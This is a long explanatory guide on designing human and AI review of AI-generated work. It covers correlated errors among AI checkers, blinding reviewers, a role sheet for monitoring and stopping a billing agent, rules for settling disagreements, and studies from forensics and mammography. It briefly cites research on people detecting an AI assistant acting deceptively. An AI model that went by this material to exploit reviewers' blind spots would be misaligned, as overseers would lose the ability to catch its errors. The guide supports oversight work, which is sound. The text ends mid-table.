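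The gap in human review may also be concentrated among a few people who submit a lot of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers merged code changes at 224 organisations. AI-written changes were less likely than others to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A team that finds the same pattern could start with the people who submit the most instead of making a rule for all AI-written code.

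### AI checkers as members of the team

An automated reviewer adds less as a second reviewer if it misses the same errors as the people on the team, other AI checkers, or the AI that produced the output.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, close to the 26% or so that another human raised. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points matched none from the human reviewers, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

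The AI reviewers, built on models from three companies, were much more alike than the human reviewers. When the researchers compared points from two AI reviews of the same paper, 20.9% of the pairs made the same criticism, compared with 3.4% for two human reviews. Part of this difference comes from length, because the AI reviews had at most five points while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so there were many more pairs of human points that could fail to match. Still, the scientists often complained that the AI reviews repeated one another.

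People and AI also seem to have different strengths. The scientists praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading the submitted code, which one expert admitted not doing regularly because it takes so long. They most often complained that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of the field's norms and, for example, required data that particle physicists don't usually publish. The AI reviewers also sometimes wrongly reported that something was missing from the paper.

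In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a similar division. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments in their comparison but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as whether it was new. The researchers also planted errors in papers. The best AI system caught 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, so even a strong checker has weak spots that don't show in its average score. No people took that test, so it doesn't show whether people and AI tend to miss the same errors.

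Adding more AI checkers helps, but less than one might expect from their number. The best single system caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models running in the same review software together caught 83.3%. Given their individual catch rates, the six would have caught over 99% if they had missed errors independently.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times caught no additional errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. People may also be bad at noticing omissions, but a reviewer with a list of what each document must contain at least knows to check for them.

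Pooling AI checkers also creates work. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and someone would have to decide which were right. Neither test with planted errors measured false alarms. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume, although most thought it made their own reviews better and faster. Having to check the AI's comments may be one reason. Another may be that people with more to review are more likely to use AI.

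A checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A model that marked another's answers tended to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Using a checker from a different company than the agent is sensible, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

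Studies of forecasting have found even higher correlations. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three companies. These figures probably overstate how correlated errors are in reviewing. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, whereas a checker often has the evidence of an error in front of it.

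A team should therefore treat a group of AI checkers as one specialist, not as several reviewers. The AI checkers can do the laborious checks, such as recalculating figures and comparing code with its description. People should still judge whether the output serves its purpose, whether it suits the field, and what is missing. In the developer survey, 71% said their reviewing had already moved towards design and intent. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI, so the team should write down which checks it has actually handed over.

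### A sample role sheet

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team with written roles, in which one scientist directed several AI agents through three experiments. The agents' instructions covered who did what, who owned each piece of work and which steps needed approval. Between 59% and 68% of the error corrections involved more than one participant. The researchers didn't run the experiments without written roles, so we don't know whether the instructions helped, but writing them takes very little effort.

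The sheet below is for an invented company whose AI agent writes changes to its billing software and installs them. Anyone on the sheet may stop the agent without asking, because a mistaken stop usually causes a short delay, while a late one may cost customers money. Only the team lead may restart it, after speaking to whoever stopped it. The monitor works only while the agent is installing a change, and never monitors a change that he owns.

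| Role | Who | Responsible for | May stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | The person who gave the agent the task | Reading the change first, stating its purpose and explaining any part of it | Yes |
| Owner | Ruth Osei; deputy Jan Ilves | The verdict on the change: whether it does what it is for, what is missing, and anything on nobody else's list | Yes |
| Security specialist | Karin Brandt | Access rights and customer data, and reporting anything else she notices | Yes |
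| Monitor | Luis Duarte | Watching the agent's log during installation, with no other work | Yes, at once, with his own stop button |
| AI checker | A model from a different company than the agent's | Recalculating bills and comparing the code with its description | No, but it can hold a change until the owner has looked |
| Team lead | Petr Novak | Sharing out the work, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review | Yes, and only he may restart it |

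## What each reviewer should see before judging

The role sheet lists who checks each change, but not what they know when they start. The owner could start by reading the AI checker's findings, and the security specialist could start by reading the owner's verdict. Either approach saves time but makes the reviewers more likely to miss the same errors.

Reviewers have to see the AI's output, but when that output is a verdict, they can examine the case first. A clinician, for example, can read a scan before seeing that the software reports a torn ligament. Reviewers can't judge a contract drafted by AI without seeing the draft, but the team can hold back other material until they have judged it, such as the AI's explanation of the draft, its confidence score and the verdict of an AI checker.

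### How a visible verdict links two reviewers' misses

Suppose the second reviewer in the worked case sees the first one's verdicts, copies them for a share s of the outputs and judges the rest independently. Each would miss a share q of errors alone. When the first reviewer misses an error, the second misses it too either by copying, with probability s, or by judging the output and getting it wrong, with probability (1 − s)q. So

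share missed by both = q × [s + (1 − s)q] = q² + s·q(1 − q).

This is the earlier formula for two reviewers, with s in place of the miss correlation r. If the second reviewer copies half of the first reviewer's verdicts, r is 0.5 and the pair catches 80.5% of errors instead of 91%. The second reviewer's own catch rate stays at 70%, because they copy the first reviewer's catches as well as the misses. A manager who looks at each reviewer's score separately would therefore not notice the problem.

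Reviewers' misses can also become correlated without the reviewers seeing each other's work. Suppose both see the verdicts of an AI checker that catches 70% of errors, and each copies half of those verdicts, choosing which ones independently. The correlation between their misses is then the square of the share each copies, or 0.25, and the pair catches about 86% of errors.

Many reviewers will look less carefully at an output if they know a colleague has accepted it. Few copy the verdict outright, but the result is much the same. The first reviewer misses 15 errors on an average day. An independent second reviewer would catch 10 or 11 of them, while one who skims the accepted outputs might catch five.

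### Showing the AI's verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work help people and which mislead them. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and rated the sentence, with a confidence score.

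The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker rated only 60.5% of them correctly, and people without its help did better. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's work, and one group saw none of it. The table compares the other groups with the group that saw none.

| What the raters saw | Where the AI's rating was right | Where the AI's rating was wrong |
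|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
| The AI's rating only | Better | No clear change |
| The rating and the confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and the rating | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, the rating and the confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each rating | No clear change | No clear change |

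Showing raters quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, raters with the evidence were 64.0% accurate and those without it were 61.5% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and rating raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. This happened even though the screen displayed warnings in several places that the material could be misleading.

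Showing evidence may do less harm because a quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The results are less clear on whether showing only the rating is safe. People who saw only the rating also did somewhat worse when it was wrong, and the experiment doesn't show that adding a confidence score causes the harm.

In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Showing them evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the full display, with rating and confidence score, now lowered accuracy overall. A display that helps new reviewers can therefore make experienced ones less accurate, so a team should repeat the comparison as its reviewers improve.

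Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report a less clear-cut result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They asked people 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, had low confidence. The questions ranged from expert science to judging whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. When the model was wrong, 61% of them adopted its suggestion.

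The 61% does not prove that the suggestions did harm, because people answered 24.6% of those questions correctly with them and 19.3% without them. The difference could be chance, but its 95% confidence interval, from −2.2 to +12.7 percentage points, makes a large loss unlikely. The questions were so hard that most people who took a wrong answer from the AI would probably have given a different wrong answer on their own. The 61% measures how readily people go along with an AI. To find out whether this makes their answers worse, a team has to compare them with people who never saw the suggestion, as both research groups did.

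When the model was right, the suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points, so they mostly helped people recognise correct answers. People also tended to settle on the first of the two answers, even when the second was right. Offering alternatives does little good if reviewers treat the first as the recommendation.

Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI break each question into smaller ones and having people answer those it was unsure about. This did not improve the detection of deception. In some conversations, the AI's questions were about the topic, such as gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. A team should write its reviewers' questions itself.

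The model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on the deception questions, so a high confidence score there would not have helped a reviewer judge whether an answer was right.

### What withholding the AI's verdict costs

Withholding the AI's verdict also deprives people of help when the AI is right, which is most of the time. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared people with and without AI advice in ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They estimate that people who saw the advice were right about 5 percentage points more often when the AI was right, and about 5 points less often when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so advice improved accuracy overall, but it reduced accuracy in the cases that reviewers are there to catch.

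Another option is to have a person and the AI judge each case separately, accept their verdict if they agree, and ask a second person if they don't. Berger and colleagues estimated the accuracy of this method by combining answers that people had already given, without testing a real team. The method was more accurate than giving one person AI advice in all ten sets, by about 4.5 points on average, partly because a second person looked at 22% to 49% of the cases.

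However, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong. Nobody looks again if the first person makes the same mistake as the AI. If the first person disagrees with the AI, the case goes to a second person, and these reviewers rejected the AI's wrong verdicts only 47% of the time. Cases that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too. Hiding the AI's verdict gives little protection against its mistakes if the team then counts that verdict as a vote.

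A compromise is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but it also makes people less willing to change their minds. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who initially disagreed with the AI kept their answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's in only 34% of the cases where it was right. A reviewer who has already committed to an answer is therefore a poor judge of whether the AI has found a real error, so someone else should settle the disagreement.

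### Showing the first reviewer's verdict

A second check is separate if the second reviewer has no contact with the first, and blinded if the second reviewer also doesn't know the first one's verdict. If two colleagues work in separate rooms but the second receives a file marked with the first one's green tick, the check is separate but not blinded.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested both arrangements in *Sequential Human Redundancy*. Participants checked the quality of chemical products, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair, while also doing two other tasks. When the second checkers could not see the first verdicts, neither member of the pair reduced their effort.

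In the other experiment, the second checkers saw the verdicts of a partner who was almost always right. They checked less as time went on, and missed more of the defects their partner had let through than people working alone did. Cymek notes in a later account that they didn't put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone. The first checkers kept up their effort, and the pairs still found more defects than one person, so the informed second check helped, though less than it could have.

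Blinding made little difference in Cymek's later experiments with simulated mammograms. The blinded pairs described earlier found 70% of the targets in the last quarter of the images. In another experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed were their partner's. Researchers had scripted these marks to show every target in the first three quarters of the images and none of the nine in the last quarter. The pairs found 67% of those nine.

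The informed second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and people working alone spent 7.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of effort. If people reduce their effort more when they have other tasks, as Cymek suggests, blinding is most valuable for reviewers who have other tasks.

Sharing the marks also had advantages. Informed second inspectors raised 0.4 false alarms each over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. The first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds per image and may have worked harder because they believed a partner would see their marks, although this result just missed statistical significance. An employer can probably keep the extra effort by hiding the verdicts during the check and revealing them later, since people in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*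 kept up their checking when they expected individual feedback.

The limited evidence from hospitals is broadly similar. Cymek cites a comparison of mammogram readings in which second readers who could not see the first reader's result had a slightly higher detection rate and slightly more false alarms than those who could.

A partner's reputation may matter less than their visible record. In a study of ultrasonic images of copper parts, which Cymek also describes, some second inspectors were told that their partner was highly experienced, but the partner had found only 66% of the flaws. These second inspectors found as many flaws as those who were told nothing. Second reviewers seem to relax after seeing a long run of correct verdicts. If so, a team has most reason to hide the verdicts of its best colleague or best AI checker.

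### Working after a robot

The first checker can be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students in Berlin looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected each board first, and they saw the defects it had supposedly marked. In fact, the robot only moved as if it were inspecting the boards. The researchers had placed the marks themselves, marking every defect on the first 240 boards but leaving five unmarked on the last 80.

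People who saw the robot's marks found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Participants inspected each image by moving a small window of sharp focus over it, and the two groups uncovered about the same area of each image and spent about the same time on the boards. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw.

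A reviewer who spends as long on outputs that a colleague also checks as on outputs they check alone may still be relying on the colleague. Time records can therefore miss slack reviewers.

The experiment doesn't show that a feeling of teamwork caused the loss. People working after the robot saw no unmarked defects in the first 240 boards, while people working alone had been finding them throughout. People miss targets more often when targets are rare, so the same loss might have appeared if ordinary software had made the marks. A team that reviews after an AI checker faces the same problem either way, because a good checker leaves few errors behind.

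### Checking together

In a joint check, two reviewers examine the same output together and may discuss it. They can combine what they know, and one can explain a doubt that the other would never have had. But they usually reach a single verdict, so if the first person to speak dismisses an error, the team has no second, independent chance to catch it.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to look for trains on the wrong route during a 32-minute simulation of a railway control room. Pairs who checked separately identified misrouted trains more accurately than pairs who checked together.

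People were also more accurate when they only had to compare two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine several. Much AI review is the harder kind of task, because a reviewer has to work out whether a contract serves its purpose, not just whether two numbers agree. A longer discussion of a contract may also reveal more than a quick exchange about a train. The result is a good reason to start with separate checks, but not to forbid reviewers from talking once each has recorded a verdict.

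The same problem can arise without any conversation, when people answer in turn and see the earlier answers. In an appendix to *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt count how many of 25 questions the majority got right. Groups who answered independently had more correct majorities than groups who saw earlier answers in every session except one, which was a tie. In one session, the independent groups had 24 correct majorities and the others had 17. A code review page works in much the same way when it shows a reviewer three earlier approvals above the approve button.

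### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared it with the FBI, whose database search returned 20 possible matches. An FBI examiner concluded that the print belonged to one of the 20, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed.

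In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert then also confirmed the match. Almost at once, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man. Mayfield went free after two weeks, and the FBI withdrew the identification.

The US Justice Department's inspector general examined the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The two men's prints were unusually similar, as one might expect of the best candidates from a search of millions. Once the examiners had seen Mayfield's print, they also began to find features in the blurred print from Madrid that weren't there. The examiner who verified the match knew that a colleague had already made it.

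A blinded examiner might have made the same mistake, because the prints were so alike. The Spanish examiners knew the FBI's conclusion and still rejected it, perhaps because they weren't judging a colleague's work. The case is therefore not proof that blinding would have prevented the arrest, but it is an example of three people agreeing with a wrong conclusion without providing three independent pieces of evidence for it.

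By the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Neither fact bears on whether two fingerprints match, but the inspector general thought that knowing them had probably contributed to the examiners' failure to take the objection seriously enough.

The case suggests that people reviewing an AI's work can benefit from examining the source material first. A fingerprint examiner can record the features of the blurred print before looking at any candidate's. Similarly, someone checking an AI's summary of a contract can note the contract's dates, sums and obligations before reading the summary. This takes longer, so a team may want to reserve it for outputs where an error would do the most harm.

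### When the law requires two people

The EU's AI Act requires a second person for decisions much like the one about Mayfield. Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport.

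The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are likely to be among the main users of such systems, so this exception could exclude many of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it to 2 December 2027.

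The article requires separate verification, but it does not explicitly require each person to judge without knowing the other's verdict. An official who confirms a match alone after seeing that a colleague has confirmed it would arguably comply. Under Recital 73, part of the Act's introductory text, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and an automatic log is a sufficient record. Both people may also see the software's proposed match, which can make them more likely to miss the same errors even if neither learns the other's verdict.

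An agency that wants more protection could show each reviewer the camera image beside several similar faces, without marking the software's choice. If the reviewer picks a different face, or none, the agency has a clear warning that the match may be wrong. Picking the same face is better evidence for the match than agreeing with a choice the reviewer has already seen.

### A protocol for a blinded check

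The easiest mistake in setting up a blinded check is to send the second reviewer only the outputs that the first one accepted, which reveals every first verdict. In the worked case, sending the 82.5 flagged outputs as well takes about four more hours of reviewing a day. It also raises the share of wrong outputs the second reviewer sees from 1.6% to 5%, which should make the errors easier to notice. A team that can't spare four hours could send a random sample of the flagged outputs, provided that the second reviewer can't tell which outputs were flagged.

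Blinding should hide conclusions but not facts that a reviewer needs. If the client said on the phone that a contract must end in June, both reviewers should know that, but neither should know whether the other has already found the end date acceptable.

The steps below are for two reviewers checking AI-written contracts using software that can hide parts of a file. They also work for reviewing an AI agent's irreversible actions if the agent can wait. They are too slow for someone watching an agent live, who should stop it first and compare notes later.

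1. **Prepare two identical files.** Each contains the contract, the instructions that the AI received, and the source documents. Remove the AI's confidence score and its account of its own work, any AI checker's verdict, and all comments, ticks and status labels.
2. **Assign the reviewers.** Choose them at random from those who know the subject, and don't tell either one who the other is. On a small team they may guess, so the verdicts matter more than the names.
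3. **Decide who gets the AI's evidence.** If quotations found by an AI checker help, give them to one reviewer and let the other search alone. Otherwise both may miss whatever the AI failed to find.
4. **Note the facts first.** For high-risk contracts, each reviewer lists the important dates, sums and obligations from the source documents before reading the AI's draft.
5. **Record a verdict.** Each reviewer accepts or flags the contract, marks the place of every suspected error and gives a reason. They don't discuss the contract until both have finished. Anyone who sees a danger that can't wait raises it immediately, and the team records that the check was no longer blinded.
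6. **Lock the verdicts.** The software saves both with the time, and nobody can overwrite them.
7. **Reveal the AI checker's findings.** Each reviewer may now add a second verdict, but the first one stays on record. If a reviewer rejects an error that the AI checker reported, a third person looks at it.
8. **Compare the two reviewers' verdicts.** If both accepted the contract and no finding is open, release it. If both flagged the same error, send it back for correction. If they differ, pass it to a third person without saying who gave which verdict.
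9. **Tell each reviewer the outcome.** Once the team knows which verdicts were right, each reviewer learns what they caught, what they missed and which of their flags were false alarms.

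## Combining verdicts and settling disagreements

A blinded check gives the team two verdicts on each output. In the worked case, the two reviewers disagree about 111 outputs a day, and the team needs a rule for handling them. Depending on the rule, the same two reviewers catch from 24.5 to 45.5 of the 50 errors.

### Four rules on the worked case

When two reviewers check the same output, a team can hold it back if either reviewer flags it, or only if both do. If the reviewers disagree, the team can use arbitration, in which a third person decides, or ask the two to talk until they agree.

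Suppose the two reviewers' verdicts are independent. Each day, both catch 24.5 of the errors (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), both miss 4.5, and they disagree about the other 21. Of the 950 correct outputs, both wrongly flag about 2 and they disagree about 90. If the third reviewer is as good as the first two, he or she catches 70% of the 21 disputed errors and wrongly upholds 5% of the 90 disputed false alarms.

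| Rule | Errors caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Outputs sent to a third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 35 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Stop if either flags | 45.5 | 93 | 0 |
| Stop only if both flag | 24.5 | 2 | 0 |
| A third person decides disagreements | 39.2 | 7 | 111 |
| Discussion, and the senior reviewer always wins | 35 | 47.5 | 0 |

If a team stops an AI's work only when both reviewers flag it, the team catches fewer errors than one reviewer working alone, because the second reviewer can overturn the first one's flags but can't add any. A team can adopt this rule by accident. For example, if two people review a code change and the software accepts it as soon as one of them approves, an error gets through unless both object.

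The result of a discussion depends on who persuades whom. If the reviewer who is right wins 80% of the disagreements, the pair catches 41.3 errors and raises about 20 false alarms, which is a good result. If the more senior or more stubborn reviewer always wins, the pair's verdicts are the same as that person's, and the employer is paying for a second reviewer who doesn't affect them.

### Matching the rule to the costs

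Stopping an output when either reviewer flags it works well where missing a bad one would be very harmful and a false alarm does little harm. An AI agent's request to delete customer records is a good example, since a needless pause takes a few minutes. The AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match has the same effect, because either person can block it.

For ordinary documents the choice is closer. Suppose a false alarm causes an hour of needless rework, and the third person spends six minutes on each disagreement. Compared with arbitration, stopping on either flag catches 6.3 more errors a day and saves 11 hours of the third person's time, but it adds 86 hours of rework. That is a net increase of 75 hours, so arbitration is the better rule unless catching each extra error is worth at least about 12 hours of work.

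Requiring both reviewers to flag an item makes sense only where a false alarm does more harm than an escape, for example if a flag freezes an innocent customer's bank account. Even if the third person's time were free, a false alarm would have to do more than three times as much harm as an escape for this rule to be better than arbitration.

A team can also hold an output when either reviewer flags it and have a third person decide whether to release it. This works well when the output can wait.

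The figures for arbitration overstate how well it works if some errors are hard for everyone. In the earlier example with a miss correlation of 0.4, each reviewer caught 99% of the easy errors and 41% of the hard ones. Nearly all the disputed errors are therefore hard, and a third person with the same skills also catches only 41% of those. The team catches about 34 errors a day, slightly fewer than one reviewer alone, but raises far fewer false alarms. If the third person catches 80% of the disputed errors, the total rises to about 39. The third person should therefore know more than the first two reviewers or have more time, preferably both.

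### Groups that discuss an AI's advice

Discussion is attractive because it needs no third person. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested how it works when people can also see an AI's verdict. They recruited 326 people online to judge whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used for this purpose. After practising with feedback, 93 people judged six cases alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which discussed the cases in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

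| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed COMPAS, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in reliance are too large for that. Individuals rejected 47% of the wrong predictions, while groups rejected only 32%. COMPAS was right in just 57% of the cases in the pool, so the groups largely lost what they gained from following its correct predictions by also following its wrong ones. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same tendency to follow its predictions would raise a team's overall accuracy but let more of the AI's errors through.

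Some groups settled disagreements by following COMPAS. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. A review team that breaks ties this way accepts every output its reviewers disagree about, because siding with the AI means accepting its output. This is the same as stopping an output only if both reviewers flag it. Under that rule, the pair in the worked case catches 24.5 errors, fewer than the 35 that one person would catch.

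The experiment may overstate how much discussion itself increases reliance. The chat opened with a message from a "risk analysis bot" repeating the COMPAS prediction, so groups saw the prediction twice. The participants also weren't judges or parole officers, and they hadn't recorded their own verdicts before the chat began.

Groups did have some advantages. They were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled COMPAS. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while for groups the gap was under 2 points. Groups and individuals differed significantly on only this one of seven fairness measures, so the finding needs to be replicated. In a further analysis, groups whose members weighed the facts differently from one another followed COMPAS less but were no more accurate.

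Pairs can also use AI advice well. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt! Understanding the Role of Task Characteristics on Peer Decision-Making*, had 128 pairs choose the best of ten travel routes. Pairs chose better routes after seeing an imperfect AI's advice than they had before, especially when there were many constraints. The researchers attribute this to pairs combining the advice with their own judgement, since the pairs didn't simply agree with the AI more. Nobody did the task alone, so the experiment doesn't show what the second person added. The pairs made an initial choice before seeing the advice, which may have given them something to test it against.

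### Adding a voice that disagrees

If groups agree with the AI too readily, a team could appoint someone to argue the other side. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave that job to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The task was again to judge reoffending risk, with 350 people in 120 groups. This time, each person recorded a prediction before seeing the AI's, and the majority decided after the discussion.

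The devil's advocate came in four versions. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either posed three short challenges at the start or joined in throughout. Only the version that argued against the AI throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). This is weak evidence, because the interval nearly includes zero and there were four versions and several outcomes to compare.

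None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, though a review team would want that reduction. The researchers had trained the predicting AI on data that included no Black defendants with few earlier offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. The gain in accuracy came mainly from the other cases, which were more like its training data.

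The advocate also had social drawbacks. Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' contributions less useful than people in groups without an advocate did. The researchers suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. The advocate sometimes repeated itself, and people decided to ignore it.

A current model would argue far better than GPT-3.5, but it might talk people out of correct judgements more often. If 95% of outputs are correct, an advocate that opposes every output is wrong 95% of the time. Reviewers would soon learn to discount its objections, so it makes more sense to use an advocate only on outputs that somebody already doubts.

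A gentler option is to show the reviewer another person's opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) describes an experiment in which 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw the verdict of another person, who had judged the reviews without the AI. These second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also more likely to reject it when it was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people were no more accurate overall. They also took longer and became more confident in their correct answers.

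Part of the reason may be that some of the opinions were poor. The researchers chose some of the advisers because they seldom agreed with the AI. Those who disagreed most matched it on only 30% of the reviews. The AI judged 75% of the reviews correctly, so these advisers can have judged at most 55% correctly. Advisers who usually agreed with the AI could have been much more accurate, but their opinions didn't raise accuracy significantly either.

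A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI. In a third, with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked followed the AI's mistakes less often without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because people chose whether to ask, those who asked may have differed from those who didn't, although Lu and colleagues tried to compare them with similar people.

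The worked case has the same difficulty as these experiments. Of the 111 outputs that the reviewers disagree about, 90 are correct, so disagreement is a good reason to check an output again but not to reject it.

### Two readers in breast screening

Breast screening is the largest source of evidence on settling disagreements in real work. In much of Europe, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. An interval cancer, which is diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one, may be an escape, although some of these tumours weren't visible at the earlier screening.

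*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) followed 805,206 women screened at 33 centres in England. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them. At least one reader wanted to recall 6.19%, and arbitration reduced this to 4.08%. Two readers with arbitration therefore recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have, and found more cancers. Most centres settle disagreements by group discussion, while some use a third reader, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. Some centres also discuss women whom both readers want to recall, which helps explain the low final recall rate.

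The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found, or about one for every 1,280 women. That raised the number of cancers found by about 10%, compared with 30% for the independent second reviewer in the worked case. The extra cancers were also smaller and more often confined to the milk duct, so finding one probably did less good, on average, than finding a typical cancer.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 women, the second radiologist's recalls added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first had found. They also added 530 false alarms, or between six and seven for each extra cancer.

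In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a score of 2 or more, they discuss the images and consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) examined the results for 487,118 women and found that one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal in 23% of the cancers detected by screening.

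The radiologists initially disagreed about 35,818 women. They recalled a quarter of them, and 697 of those recalled had cancer. Of the women they dismissed, 97 were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening (an "interval cancer") and another 243 at that screening. Some of these tumours will have grown in the meantime, so the dismissals weren't all mistakes. Still, women whose images the radiologists had discussed and dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer as women whom both radiologists had scored as normal.

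A flag is therefore still informative after the team overrules it. A team reviewing AI output could keep its dismissed flags and re-examine a sample after a few months, or check the next output on the same subject more carefully.

The general pattern of these results carries over to AI review better than the size of the effects. Radiologists, like reviewers, look for rare problems in a long series of mostly normal cases. But radiologists specialise in one kind of image, and follow-up tests usually show whether a recall was right. A reviewer who flags a clause in a contract may never find out whether it would have caused trouble.

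### When AI decides how many people look

Having two radiologists read every mammogram takes a lot of their time. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI can tell which women need a second reading. For half of the 105,934 women, two radiologists read the images without AI, as usual. For the other half, an AI program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored each set of images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the sets scored 1 to 9, and two read the sets scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

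Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
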